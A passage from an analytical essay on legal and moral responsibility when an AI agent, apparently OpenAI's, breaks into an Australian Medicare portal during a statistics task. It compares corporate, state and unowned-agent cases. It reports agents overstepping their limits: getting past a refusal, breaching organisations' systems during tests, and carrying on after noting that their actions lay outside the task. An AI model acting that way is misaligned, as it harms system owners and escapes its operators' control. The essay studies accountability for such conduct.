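Kwon described the agent differently at the hearing, saying that AI agents "can be used in an accidental way, which is what happened here". This description treats the agent as a tool that OpenAI was using. Dana McKay, a computing scholar at RMIT University in Melbourne, also questioned the idea that the agent had acted on its own. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, she called the word "misaligned" a bit disingenuous, because developers build these models to overcome obstacles.

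Other developers' intrusions produced similar sentences. Anadolu Agency headlined its July 2026 report "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests", making the models the subject of the verb although someone had misconfigured the tests. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had found no cases "where it interacted with Australian government systems" without authorisation, and "it" meant the AI. A Ukrainian news site reported that Google's Gemini had autonomously gained access to three companies' systems during a security test in May. "Autonomously" is the journalist's word, so it is weak evidence of how Google described the event.

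Naming the model does not determine who should answer for the harm. It may reflect lawyers' caution, or it may be the most accurate short description of what happened.

### Three agents

The Medicare agent belonged to a private company. Suppose instead that Canada's health ministry had run the same agent on the same harmless task, and the agent had broken into the same portal. Or suppose that a start-up releases a model for anyone to download, and a customer uses it to run an agent on servers paid for years in advance. The start-up goes bankrupt and the customer dies, but the agent keeps collecting health statistics and later breaks into the portal.

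| | OpenAI's agent | A Canadian ministry's agent | An agent nobody runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of state responsibility | No state, on the known facts | Canada, if the intrusion breached an obligation | No state, though the host must act once it knows |
| As-if view | Staff who ran the test or delayed the warning | Officials who set up and supervised the agent | The founders or the customer, if careless |
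| Realism about group agents | The company, most clearly for the delay | Canada, if officials could have foreseen it | Nobody |
| Authorisation without a group mind | The company owes compensation | Canada owes compensation | Nobody |
| Recognition view | OpenAI, because others hold it to account | Canada, for the same reason | Nobody, until a court or government picks someone |
| State as conscious subject | Staff only, if blame requires feeling | Canada, which could feel guilt | Nobody, unless the agent feels |

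### The company's agent

Under the rules of attribution, Australia has no claim against the United States for the break-in itself. OpenAI is not an organ of the American state, and nothing in the reports suggests that officials in Washington directed the agent or adopted its actions afterwards. A state can also be responsible for its own failure to act. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the deaths of 44 British sailors whose ships struck mines in its waters, because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. But the American government could hardly have known in June about an intrusion that OpenAI had not yet noticed.

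Australia therefore had only its own law to use against a foreign company. The obvious offence is unauthorised access to restricted data. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, told Information Age that an AI agent is not a person in law and therefore "cannot hold intent or knowledge at all". To win a conviction, the state would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had intent or knowledge, which he thought would be very difficult if the agent had acted in ways nobody foresaw.

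Convicting a company without convicting a director is easier under Australian federal law than it was under English law after the *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank. An Australian court can find that a company intended an offence if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the conduct. This is close to Peter French's idea that a company's intentions lie in its policies and procedures. But the law also requires that an employee, agent or officer of the company carried out the act, and "agent" normally means a person. The prosecution would probably have to argue that OpenAI's staff gained access to the portal by running a program, and then show that the company's culture tolerated break-ins. That would be hard to prove, because the staff thought they were testing whether a model could look up statistics.

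The as-if theorist and the realist can both set criminal law aside and ask who deserves blame, and both will find plenty of blame for the delay. From 12 August at the latest, OpenAI had the information, the means to send an email and a choice that mattered to other people, which satisfies all of List and Pettit's conditions. An as-if theorist will want to know which employees decided to wait, and Kwon's explanation is an admission that somebody did.

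Blame for the intrusion is less certain, because it depends on what the company knew in June about how its agents reacted to a refusal. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thought OpenAI could easily have prevented it, for instance by disconnecting the computer from the internet. But an agent needs some internet access to research public statistics, so disconnecting it would have ended the test. It would have been fairer to expect OpenAI to limit the agent to reading public pages. McKay's remark also counts against the company, because a developer that trains a model to get past obstacles has some reason to expect that it will.

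None of this has to be settled before OpenAI pays for the damage. If Services Australia billed the company for its investigators' time and for closing the portal, it would need to show only that OpenAI had put the agent to work and that the agent did the damage while working. OpenAI could object, as Hobbes's wool merchant would, that it had never authorised a break-in. But a web server cannot check whether whoever sends it commands was authorised to send them, so Services Australia was in the position of Caire facing the Mexican officers, not of the wool seller. Authorising the task should be enough to make the company liable for how its agent carried it out, so the claim does not need a theory of corporate minds.

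The recognition view leads to the same verdict about OpenAI more easily but explains it less well. Albanese called Altman, a committee questioned Kwon, and the company apologised, so in practice OpenAI was answerable. But under police practice there was nothing to investigate, because nobody had reported a crime. A recognition theorist can describe both responses accurately, but to call either one a mistake, she would need a reason other than the fact that people responded as they did.

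### The ministry's agent

If a Canadian ministry had run the agent, "Our models took actions we did not intend" would have been a poor answer to an international tribunal, though it is a good answer to a prosecutor who must prove intent. The ministry is an organ of the Canadian state, and a state is responsible even when its officials exceed their instructions. Nobody would need to decide whether software can itself be an organ, because running the agent is part of the ministry's own conduct.

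Even if the agent's conduct is attributed to Canada, Canada may not have broken any rule. Governments disagree about when entering another state's computers is unlawful in itself. Jeremy Wright, then the British attorney general, said in 2018 that he was not persuaded that international law specifically banned violating sovereignty by cyber operations, beyond the existing ban on intervening in another state's affairs. In 2019 the French defence ministry took a much stricter view, that a state could violate France's sovereignty by penetrating French systems. If the British position is right, an agent that read some program files and left a test file behind may not have made Canada responsible for a wrongful act.

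A government could also weaken the claim against it by hiring a contractor. The International Law Commission's commentary on the articles says that a state that gives lawful instructions to people outside its organs does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. Suppose the Canadian ministry asks a consulting firm for a table of Australian health spending, and the firm's agent breaks into the portal to get it. Unless the ministry controlled the operation, Canada would probably not be responsible, even though it requested the same table and received the same stolen figures. The rule makes sense for human contractors, who can be expected to understand that an instruction to collect statistics does not permit burglary. It makes much less sense for AI agents, because the ministry's own agent and the consultant's might be copies of one model. Governments that want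 to hold one another to account should treat an agent that does a ministry's work as the ministry's, whoever runs it.

Fleming's theory works best in the ministry's case. Canada would owe compensation because its representatives put the agent to work, and the debt would survive a change of government and the agent's replacement by a newer model. Canadian taxpayers would pay, and under Pasternak's test most of them are willing participants in their state. If the cabinet or the ministry had been warned that such agents break into systems and used one anyway, realists would also blame Canada, while as-if theorists would blame the officials who ignored the warning. Both camps would award Australia the same compensation.

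Someone who thinks states are conscious can also expect Canada to feel remorse. Australia would gain little from this, because it could not tell real remorse from a well-written speech by Canada's prime minister.

### The agent nobody runs

When the agent has outlived its operator, Australia could ask the country that hosts its servers to switch them off. Once the host's government knows about the intrusions, it has a duty not to let its territory be used for them, and Australia can complain if it refuses. This makes the host answerable for what it does next, but not for the break-in that has already happened. If the host's intelligence service found the agent useful and deliberately kept it running, the agent's later intrusions might count as the host's, as the occupation of the American embassy became Iran's act once Khomeini had approved it.

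A responsibility gap opens here if the founders and the customer were careful. Lawmakers have begun to notice the conditions that would produce such a gap. A House of Commons committee's November report, summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, lists ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including inadequate liability arrangements and insufficient protection against models whose release nobody can reverse. Witnesses had told the committee that developers cannot reliably recall some models once people have copied them widely. The founders' decision to release the model is the natural place to look for fault. A realist can still blame the bankrupt company, but a company that no longer exists cannot apologise or pay.

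The agent itself may have the information and control that List and Pettit require for responsibility. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote that what they were doing was outside their task. Noticing a limit is part of moral judgement, but it falls well short of the reflexive autonomy that Erskine requires, and an agent that notices the limit and carries on gives us little reason to think that blame would change its conduct. Authorisation theory does not help either. For Hobbes, an actor without a commission binds only himself. That rule is useful to the injured party when the actor has property to compensate them with, but a program with some prepaid server time has almost none.

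A court could name the AI agent as defendant, as medieval courts did with pigs. This would make more sense if the agent held money that the court could seize.

People who lose something to such an agent still need compensation, and governments have solved a similar problem for oil spills. Since the 1970s an international fund, financed by levies on companies that receive oil by sea, has compensated victims of tanker spills when the tanker's owner cannot pay. It can pay even when nobody has identified the tanker, if the claimants show that the oil came from one. List's liability transfer would need a similar fund behind it, because a firm that accepts full responsibility for its system may not last as long as the system does. A levy on companies that train or host powerful models could pay Services Australia's costs without anybody deciding that the companies had done wrong. There would still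 be nobody to blame, which is the right result if everyone involved was careful.

### Naming the machine as the culprit

Erskine worries about what she calls misplaced responsibility, in which people blame a machine and feel relieved of duties that are still theirs. This is almost the opposite of a responsibility gap, because somebody is responsible. In Kneer and Christen's experiments, participants partly excused the humans behind an autonomous weapon, which suggests that such misplacement can happen.

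Blaming a thing does not always excuse its owner. In 1840 the captain of an American merchant brig, the *Malek Adhel*, attacked several ships without his owners' knowledge. The US Supreme Court accepted that the owners were innocent, but in 1844 it upheld the forfeiture of the brig, which Justice Joseph Story said the law "treated as the offender". The owners got their cargo back but lost a valuable ship. If a court had declared OpenAI's agent the culprit and ordered the company to delete it, OpenAI would have lost a model that it would probably have replaced within a year or two anyway. Blaming an AI system therefore excuses its makers when losing the system would do them little harm.

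Albanese and his ministers called the agent rogue but blamed the company. It was harder to hold the company liable in law, because an offence that requires intention is difficult to apply to a break-in that no person intended. To address this, one of the recommendations they accepted asks officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops an "AI model that engages in harmful conduct" and does not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

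Australia already has an offence of this kind for bribery. Since 2024, a company has been liable if an associate bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. That offence requires the associate to commit a crime, which a machine without legal personality cannot do. This is presumably why the proposal refers to harmful conduct instead. The wording lets a court attribute the conduct to the AI model and still find the company guilty, based only on what the company did beforehand. According to Bot Mutiny, citing the *Guardian*, Albanese did not directly say whether the Medicare break-in would have been an offence under the new rules.

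The word "rogue" can also be convenient for the portal's owner, Services Australia, which was running an old system that accepted commands from strangers and did not notice the intrusion for almost three months. Marles said in November that the review had found Australia's cyber defences "really good", but the government has kept the review secret, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the fault was the government's. Any fault on its part does not reduce OpenAI's responsibility.

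Erskine developed the idea of misplaced responsibility with war in mind. She and Steven Miller, an American security scholar, have led research on what happens when governments use AI to help decide whether to go to war. They worry about leaders who defer to a system's advice, systems whose reasoning nobody can explain to a parliament or an ally, and the effects on military and political institutions that come to depend on AI. Erskine fears that leaders will be less restrained if the decision seems to belong to the machine, and that they will mistake a prediction for a fact. International law allows a state to defend itself against an armed attack, and many lawyers would include an attack that is about to happen. A system's estimate that a neighbour will probably attack next year meets neither condition, but a cabinet may act as if it did.

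Suppose the same security cabinet had a system that recommended a strike. The models in Payne's 2026 crisis simulations never chose to give way, so a cabinet that relied on such advice might not hear the case for waiting unless a minister made it. If the intelligence turned out to be wrong, international law would attribute the strike to the state whether or not any minister had examined that intelligence. The victims could claim compensation, but the ministers would not pay it themselves, and they might already have told themselves that the system had made the decision.
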